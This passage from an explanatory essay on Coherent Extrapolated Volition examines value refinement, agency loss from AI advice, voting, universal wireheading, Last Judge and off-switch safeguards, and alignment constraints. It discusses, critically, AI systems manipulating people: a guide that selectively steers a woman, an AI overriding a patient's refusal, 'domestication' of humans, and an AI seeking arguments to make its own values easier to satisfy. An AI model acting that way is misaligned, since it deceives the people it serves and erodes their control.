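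It also requires that she now value the plan exactly as highly as she expects, on average, to value it after reflection. This requirement resembles Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, and it rules out the button that makes Omar adore his bare field, because he can predict the change. London and Mohseni say their results are about making existing commitments more precise, and they set aside the transformative experiences that Paul and Pettigrew discuss. The theorem therefore gives an AI a reason to help people understand what they value, but no reason to give them new values.

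The theorem offers less protection against a biased guide. People can refine their values by talking to others, and the gain it guarantees is measured by the woman's own expectations. An AI that knew her well might mention only the distinctions that would lead her towards moving in. She would still expect to benefit from the conversation, because she wouldn't know how the AI had chosen what to mention.

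Refinement can also reveal agreement, which matters because CEV acts first where people's wishes agree. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. The arborist wants its seeds and the baker wants its rind. Suppose each values the part they want at 9 and the rest at 1. Cutting the orange in half gives each 5, but dividing it by parts gives each 9. London and Mohseni also prove that when two people bargain over something whose parts they may value differently, both can expect to gain from finding out whether they do. Some conflicts will remain, as when two people both want to be chief.

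### Good advice and fewer options

Even an AI that understands people perfectly and aims only to help them might gradually narrow the range of things they choose. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) simulates a person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally good on average. Random events make each option slightly more or less attractive over 10,000 steps. Without an AI, the person keeps choosing all four. With an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most, each recommendation makes that option a little more attractive. The AI's influence is only 1/200 as strong as that of the random events, but by the end the person almost always chooses the same option.

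Small pushes from the AI matter because they all go in the same direction. Random pushes of size 1 partly cancel out, so after 10,000 of them an option's value is typically about 100 from where it started. If the AI adds a push of 0.005 in a constant direction each time, those pushes add up to 50. The AI's influence also reinforces itself, since making an option more attractive gives the AI more reason to recommend it.

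An AI that kept to its original picture of the person's values still narrowed the choices, though less. A fixed limit on how far the AI could shift an option's value worked better. Mitelut and colleagues argue from this that AI systems should have a separate aim of preserving agency, meaning people's control over their present and future goals. They would penalise losses of agency so heavily that perhaps no economic gain could outweigh them.

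The simulation shows how narrowing could happen, but not how likely it is, because the researchers assumed that advice always makes the recommended option more attractive. The person also collected considerably more reward with the AI than without it. Hedonists who take reward to stand for pleasure should call this an improvement, as should anyone who counts only the satisfaction of present desires. The narrowing is a loss only if the abandoned options were worth keeping, either for their own sake or in case circumstances changed.

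People also give up options deliberately. Someone who marries, or who practises the cello for ten years, has given up other lives they could have led. Counting options would not distinguish these choices from the AI's influence, whereas Ammann's test depends on whether the cellist chose to practise and could have stopped.

As a practical start, Mitelut and colleagues suggest checking an AI's actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration forbids slavery and arbitrary arrest, but this check would probably not catch an assistant that made three out of four hobbies seem dull. They also consider the objection that no AI could talk people out of basic needs such as food. They reply that under what they call the "domestication" of humans, people could keep those needs, and even the feeling of control, after losing most of their real control over the future.

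In *Humanity Compatible*, the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023) raises a related worry about AIs that satisfy preferences. Wright imagines a patient who refuses a treatment because he fears the pain, although he knows it would be best for him. An AI that serves his preferences over his whole life might decide that he "really" wants the treatment and manipulate him into having it. If he strongly objected to manipulation, the AI might treat him like a child who won't take her medicine. Wright wants an AI that follows Immanuel Kant in treating people's capacity to choose as more than a means to their good. Such an AI would first respect the patient's refusal, and then help him with his fear.

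A defender of CEV can reply that most people, on reflection, want others to respect their refusals, so the two AIs might treat the patient identically. But if a society slowly stopped minding manipulation, an AI that protected refusals only because people wanted it to would stop protecting them, while Wright's AI would continue.

### From extrapolation to voting

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to keep humanity in charge of its own destiny, and thought people might later vote directly on their future, once they had grown up further. Voting would give them the actual control that Mitelut and colleagues want to protect, and they wouldn't have to trust an AI's account of what they would have wanted.

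Putting the decision to a vote would also change the standard, because CEV can be based on people as they were before the AI acted, while a vote depends on what people want when it is held. By then they may have lived with the AI for decades. The AI could therefore have shaped the values that decide the vote, bringing back the feedback loop that CEV avoids at the beginning. An early vote would reduce the AI's influence, but the voters would lack much of the knowledge and maturity that extrapolation was meant to supply. Waiting would give them more of both but also expose them to more influence. Earlier decisions could even change who the voters are, as a vote to edit the genes for psychopathy would.

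Voting by itself doesn't prevent drift either. Voters normally compare a proposal with the way things are, so all 20 changes in the earlier example would pass. A constitution could require the total distance from the founders' values to stay below 30 points, but that would bring back the permanent veto, which would have blocked some of the moral progress since 1800.

A milder rule would let communities keep older ways of life and let people move between them. Voters could then see what a change had replaced, and some of them could go back. Dearnaley says he would worry less if humanity were spreading to other stars and its values were diverging, because some descendants would probably keep each thing he would miss. He expects values to change faster than people can settle other stars, but separate communities on Earth would not depend on interstellar travel. They would need protection from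 their neighbours, and their children would need to know enough about other places to want to leave.

Voters would also need to know where a popular series of changes was heading, and the AI might be the only one able to tell them. If it strictly followed Yudkowsky's rule against arguing with people, it would have to let them approve each change without telling them which changes were likely to follow. It could instead publish forecasts without recommending how to vote, though its choice of what to forecast would still influence voters.

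## An extrapolated humanity that chooses bliss

Running CEV once, before the AI has acted on anyone, would keep the AI's influence out of the result, but people today might still find the result unacceptable. Suppose designers run the procedure exactly as Yudkowsky described it and find that nearly all extrapolated people want universal wireheading. Machines would stimulate everyone's brain to produce steady, intense pleasure without craving, and would keep everyone healthy and safe for as long as possible.

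If the designers accept this result, CEV gives no protection against the future that many of its critics fear most. If they reject it because that future is terrible, they are judging the extrapolation by a standard that did not come from it, and a critic could ask why they didn't give the AI that standard to begin with. They would still be relying on the outside standard if they argued that the extrapolation must have gone wrong and their only evidence was the result itself.

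Hardly anyone in the Chinese survey called universal pleasure a good future, so the extrapolation would have to change many minds, which it might do. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend extrapolation partly because it could make people's values simpler and more consistent. They ask whether someone who could choose their own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream. People who kept simplifying their values might end up with pleasure alone, since someone with a single value never has to trade it against another.

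The choice of bliss also has to be nearly unanimous for the dilemma to be at its hardest, because CEV gives extra weight to strong preferences. If the extrapolated selves of a tenth of humanity badly wanted ordinary lives, the AI would probably leave each person to choose.

### Drifting into bliss and choosing it

Arbital warns that a civilisation might accidentally bliss itself out while altering its own brains. People might dull an anxiety, become easier to please, and then make changes that their earlier selves would have refused. An AI that merely predicted this future and provided it might hurry people into a mistake.

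Unlike prediction, extrapolation excludes bliss that results from careless brain surgery, but not bliss that people choose after hearing the arguments for and against it.

### The part of us that recoils

People who distrust CEV often imagine something horrible that humanity might want. Yudkowsky replies that CEV works from the same judgment that makes them say "Yuck" to that outcome. If a world of universal bliss appals us, the AI would take that reaction into account. It would also predict later reactions, so that if people would scream at some future, it could change course now.

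This is a good answer to the fear that CEV would repeat the errors of an AI with a short list of goals. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a powerful genie, told only to maximise pleasure, that fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience it can have. They treat our dislike of this outcome as evidence that we value more than pleasure. CEV is designed to use that dislike, which the genie has no reason to care about.

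But extrapolation can also change the reaction. Suppose Fred recoils from universal bliss because he wrongly expects people to get bored and the machines to break down, and because he wants to watch his daughter grow up and despises the idea of lying still for ever. Knowing more would remove his fears about boredom and breakdowns. More thought might strengthen or weaken his wish to be with his daughter. If he wishes he were less contemptuous of other people's pleasures, the clause about the people we wish we were could remove his contempt. After extrapolation, he might no longer recoil from universal bliss at all.

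Designers cannot avoid this by preserving all of people's current reactions. Yudkowsky wants the AI to discover horrors that we do not yet recognise, and his example is how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. A procedure that can teach people to recoil from segregation can also remove existing reactions, such as horror at interracial marriage. No simple rule would allow both changes and still protect Fred's horror of bliss.

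The AI could at least report what removed Fred's horror at bliss. If a few facts were enough, his horror was a mistake that information could correct, like his guess that the diamond was in box A. If it disappeared only after the AI had modelled a calmer, less proud Fred who was easier to please, the extrapolation may have shown just that a rather different man would like bliss. Someone would still have to decide whether that man was wiser than Fred or just more contented.

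Fred's explanation of why bliss disgusts him would not settle the question, because he might be confident and still mistaken. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Very few men noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained why they had chosen that face.

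### Vetoes, a judge and an off switch

Yudkowsky offers some safeguards in case an extrapolation goes badly. Under his original rules, a self far removed from present people has more power to forbid than to command. Suppose, for illustration, that a command loses half its force with each step away from the present person, and a veto loses a tenth. After five steps, a command would keep about 3% of its force and a veto about 59%. If only very distant selves wanted bliss, they could do little to impose it.

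They might try to get the same result by vetoing every other future, on the grounds that ordinary life contains too much suffering. Yudkowsky's rules largely block this, because they require little agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures but a great deal to steer humanity into one. But the rules would not help if people came to favour bliss after a short explanation. He also demoted the rules later in the same paper, so an extrapolated humanity set on bliss could set them aside.

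Yudkowsky suggests a separate safeguard called the Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He is uneasy about the idea because he thinks something about any good future is bound to horrify us. In an Arbital example, ancient Greeks build a CEV and are dismayed to find that its outcome contains no glorious deaths in battle. Looking may lead them to reject a better world than their own, but if they refuse on principle to look, a programming error may turn them all into paperclips.

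A yes-or-no answer limits how much the judge's own values can shape the future. Arbital suggests putting the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody can use what the judge saw to design a more agreeable result. Yudkowsky would allow a project perhaps three attempts at defining an extrapolation, and he thinks a team that needs more is incompetent. Choosing among three results gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them four.

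If the judge rejects bliss out of horror, the judge has overruled the extrapolation. Yudkowsky permits this ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"), but he does not permit the programmers to adjust a running CEV until it gives a result they prefer.

Yudkowsky supports the ban on programmers steering the outcome by imagining that al-Qaeda terrorists are about to build a powerful AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise them not to write their own morality into it, since they may be wrong in ways they cannot see. They would give him the same advice, so he thinks he should follow it. For the same reason, he does not include a list of inalienable rights. He expects that if he listed ten, at least three would be mistakes, and a right not to live in permanent bliss could be one of those mistakes.

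Yudkowsky writes that a CEV has "no moral authority", and that he would refuse to help people get certain things even if their extrapolated wishes agreed. He can therefore refuse to help bring about a future of bliss that CEV chooses. He would be judging that future by a standard from outside the extrapolation, but he would not be imposing another future in its place. Refusing still carries a risk, because he also expects less careful developers to keep trying to build powerful AIs, and their failures could kill everyone.

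Arbital describes a more elaborate check, which it designed for the possibility that most extrapolated people turn out to be selfish.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition.
2. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, and asks them only whether the first result is too horrible to allow.
3. If they reject it, the AI repeats the extrapolation without those parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power.
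4. The extrapolated contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

This would probably not stop an extrapolation that chose bliss out of kindness. Step 3 removes selfishness, but wanting everyone to feel wonderful is not selfish. The contributors also vote as their extrapolated selves, so the process that removed Fred's horror might already have removed theirs. Only a judge who has not been extrapolated is sure to react to the result as a present-day person would, and such a judge may well have present-day prejudices too.

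### Which idealised self should judge?

The dilemma assumes there is a fact about what well-informed people would want. Philosophers raised doubts about this before CEV existed, when discussing theories on which a person's good is whatever they would want with full information.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how a person could learn enough to compare all the lives open to her. Descriptions may not be enough, because some lives have to be lived to be understood. If she tries them one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. A woman who has lived in a modern city cannot then discover what it is like to grow up in an isolated religious community and know nothing else. Wiping her memory before each life would solve that problem, but she would have to recover all the memories at the end, and Sobel doubts she would be sane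 enough to judge the lives.

Bliss is an especially hard case. If a model of Fred samples the greatest possible pleasure and wants nothing else afterwards, he may have learned how good it is, or the experience may have retrained him, as Byrnes thinks a drug retrains the person who takes it. His preference would look the same either way. If he refuses the pleasure without trying it, a hedonist can object that he doesn't know what it is like.

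Sobel also fears that an idealised self might see the ordinary person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this person would be better off dead. A reader of Arbital's article suggests giving the idealised self only knowledge and skills that the ordinary person could acquire with enough time and resources. It would then regard the ordinary person as misinformed rather than hopeless. That may answer the worry about death, but it would not rule out an idealised self that had grown used to bliss, since an ordinary person with enough time and resources could have an electrode implanted.

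Connie Rosati's objection, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), rests on the claim that people need certain traits to appreciate certain facts. Someone may need to be reckless to grasp the appeal of a dangerous life and cautious to grasp the appeal of a quiet one. A judge who could fully appreciate both might have no settled character of her own, and it is unclear why her preferences should count as advice about what is good for me.

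A defender of CEV can answer that nobody has to experience every life. Yudkowsky asks only for an approximate model of what humanity as a whole would want. Fred can learn that the machines won't break down without taking on a cautious man's character. But a more modest extrapolation also gives less reason to override Fred's present horror of bliss.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), emphasises that different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values. If the person is Fred, one idealised version of him might read philosophy for a thousand years, and another might raise a family and then travel. Asking an idealised Fred to choose between these procedures doesn't help, because someone must first decide how to idealise him. Carlsmith thinks that imagining such selves can inform a decision, but that at some point people have to decide what to care about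 without an ideal self to settle it.

To avoid circularity, Yudkowsky says the AI must start with something more basic than how a wiser Fred would define wisdom, such as how Fred would define it if he knew more and thought faster, and then build on the answer. He accepts that different starting points might lead to different stable results, and does not mind as long as each is a "Nice Place to Live". This standard does not settle the dispute about bliss, because people who disagree about bliss also disagree about which results would meet it.

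If some reasonable extrapolation procedures favour bliss and others do not, the designers can partly escape the dilemma. CEV is supposed to leave options open when its predictions vary widely, and Yudkowsky could extend that caution to disagreement between procedures. CEV itself would then give the AI a reason to avoid an irreversible step. The dilemma remains if every reasonable procedure favours bliss, and Carlsmith's objection gives no reason to think that impossible.

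### The case for accepting bliss

Hedonic utilitarians want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, whoever feels it, so they would say that refusing bliss is the danger. If ten billion people averaged 5 points of pleasure a day and could have 30, each day of delay would lose 250 billion points. Some of those people are in agony and would never have to suffer again. On this view, a Last Judge who rejected bliss because he found it undignified would be prolonging their pain to suit his own taste.

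Utilitarians can also question how much weight the judge's horror deserves. Some people refuse the experience machine because they fear it will malfunction or prefer what is familiar, and a picture of motionless bodies may repel viewers however the people in it feel. If careful reflection removed these reactions, utilitarians would see no reason to bring them back at the last moment.

In *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, Tomasik worries that extrapolated humanity would accept too much suffering. Some people want to spread life throughout the universe however much it suffers. Others oppose utilitronium, which is matter arranged to produce as much well-being as possible, and want the world to keep some suffering. Tomasik does not want these values included. He hopes that more knowledge would remove some of them, but points out that people still disagree about abortion after much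 careful thought.

He also argues that programmers cannot leave their own values out. They have to decide whether to extrapolate only living humans or also animals, the dead and people who might have been born, and then choose among an enormous number of ways to extrapolate them. Small differences in which intuitions the procedure emphasises could lead to very different futures. Arbital defends including only living people on the grounds that they can object if ignored, and can vote to protect animals if they care about animals. This is a sensible way to avoid a fight, but it would not satisfy a utilitarian if humanity chose bliss for itself and left wild animals to suffer.

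Unlike a typical hedonic utilitarian, Tomasik gives far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. In an update from 2013–14, he says he has become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV, because cooperation means giving up some of what you want to avoid ending up with nothing.

Hedonists face the same dilemma in reverse if extrapolated people reject bliss after full reflection. A hedonist would then have to either accept what she considers an enormous loss or overrule them by a standard that did not come from the extrapolation. Even if they chose bliss, the genie's tiny minds might produce more pleasure from the same resources. In that case, a strict hedonic utilitarian would have a reason to replace Fred rather than stimulate him.

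### Should evolved values have authority?

Hedonists who attribute people's attachment to reality to natural selection can explain their resistance to bliss the same way. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what such arguments mean for AI. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. A debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill, because selection favours values that help people reproduce, whether or not those values are correct.

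Some of these arguments apply only to particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, which is harder to explain as an aid to reproduction. They later defended hedonism. But a hedonist who uses evolution to discredit the love of reality must explain why it doesn't also discredit valuing pleasure, which evolved too. If the argument discredits every human value, it doesn't support bliss and leaves designers with no values to put in an AI.

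One could try to avoid the problem by defining correct values as those people would hold after ideal reflection, much as Arbital does. Dale and Saad reply that evolution could still matter. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief after learning how it evolved. By this person's own standard, the belief is mistaken. Learning about evolution is part of knowing more, so debunking arguments could change which wishes survive CEV and which of them agree. Fred might lose his horror of bliss just by learning where that horror came from.

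The order in which Fred hears the arguments could then determine the result. Dale and Saad warn that an AI might seek out debunking arguments that would replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy. An extrapolation could go wrong in a similar way if it examined the origins of Fred's love of reality much more thoroughly than those of his love of pleasure.

They think it is safer for an AI to respond too little to debunking arguments than too much. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from most mistakes but must not adopt goals that would destroy her future. This is a strong argument for delaying bliss, because people who wait a century can still choose it, while people who have chosen it may never want to leave, even if the choice was a mistake. A hedonist can answer that waiting is also irreversible for those who suffer and die in the meantime.

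Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks. In their example, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges actions by duties and rules) and a defender of common-sense morality, and they act only if all three agree. Suppose each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving permanent bliss. If their errors are independent, all three will do so only 0.8% of the time. But if bliss is right and each has an 80% chance of approving it, all three will approve it only 51% of the time. Their errors may not be independent, though, because all three are copies of one model.

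The proposal assumes that doing nothing for a while is usually safer than acting. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this is false in combat or when driving on a motorway. A hedonic utilitarian would say it is false in any world that contains great suffering.

### Fixed constraints and negotiated standards

Some writers on alignment favor limits on AI behavior that don't depend entirely on what people would want. *Position*, published in June 2026, proposes that an AI should try to solve people's problems competently while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. The AI may not relax these constraints to get better results. It might find that exaggerating a treatment's chances makes patients more likely to complete it, but it still could not exaggerate them, even if the patients would approve on reflection.

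These constraints would stop an AI from luring people into bliss with false promises. They would also make it harder to offer a version of Nozick's machine that hides from its users that their friends are imaginary. But they would not obviously prevent an honest AI from giving electrodes to well-informed adults who asked for them. A humanity that wanted bliss could change any law that prohibited this.

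The argument for the constraints also weakens in this case. *Position* defends accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules because people need them to achieve almost any goal. People in permanent bliss would have no goals. The machines would need accurate information to keep them alive, but nobody would ask questions that needed an honest answer.

Designers would need a further constraint to rule out bliss itself, perhaps a rule that people must always be able to reconsider how they live. That might be a good rule, but it would need its own defence. Hedonists would object that it puts freedom above relief from suffering, and Yudkowsky might count it among the rights that programmers are likely to get wrong.

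Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would give up the search for one goal that represents humanity. They consider CEV too abstract to turn into a working design. They also note that better information does not settle what to do when a person's values really change, because the new values need not be more rational than the old. Instead of a single goal, they want people to negotiate standards for each role an AI fills. A good assistant, for example, would admit when it was unsure what someone valued, help them make an informed decision, and not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It would let the person's values develop without manipulation.

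If Fred asked such an assistant for permanent bliss, it would presumably explain what he would be giving up and make sure nobody was pressuring him, but it would not decide for his daughter. Tan and colleagues also allow for vetoes in some negotiations. They suggest copyright holders might be able to block an AI from copying their work even if most users wanted it to. People who wanted to keep living ordinary lives could claim a similar veto over any plan to include them in permanent bliss.

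*Position* criticises this approach because people with bad values may negotiate bad standards. If all the negotiators had come to favour bliss, they could agree on standards that allowed it, and a critic would again have to accept the agreement or appeal to something outside it.

Both proposals therefore move the dilemma more than they solve it, because someone still has to say which outcomes or methods are unacceptable and defend that judgement against people who sincerely want them. The timing of the judgement does matter, though. *Position* recommends publishing the constraints with reasons and keeping them open to challenge, which lets people argue about a rule before anything depends on it. A Last Judge would have to decide alone, soon after seeing something shocking.

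Having many assistants instead of one powerful AI would also mean that nobody had to choose bliss for the whole world, but bliss could still become nearly universal if people accepted it one at a time. In Weijers's experiments, people were more willing to enter an experience machine when their family and friends had already entered their own. Fred's assistant might respect his refusal, but each friend who accepted would leave him with fewer people to stay for.
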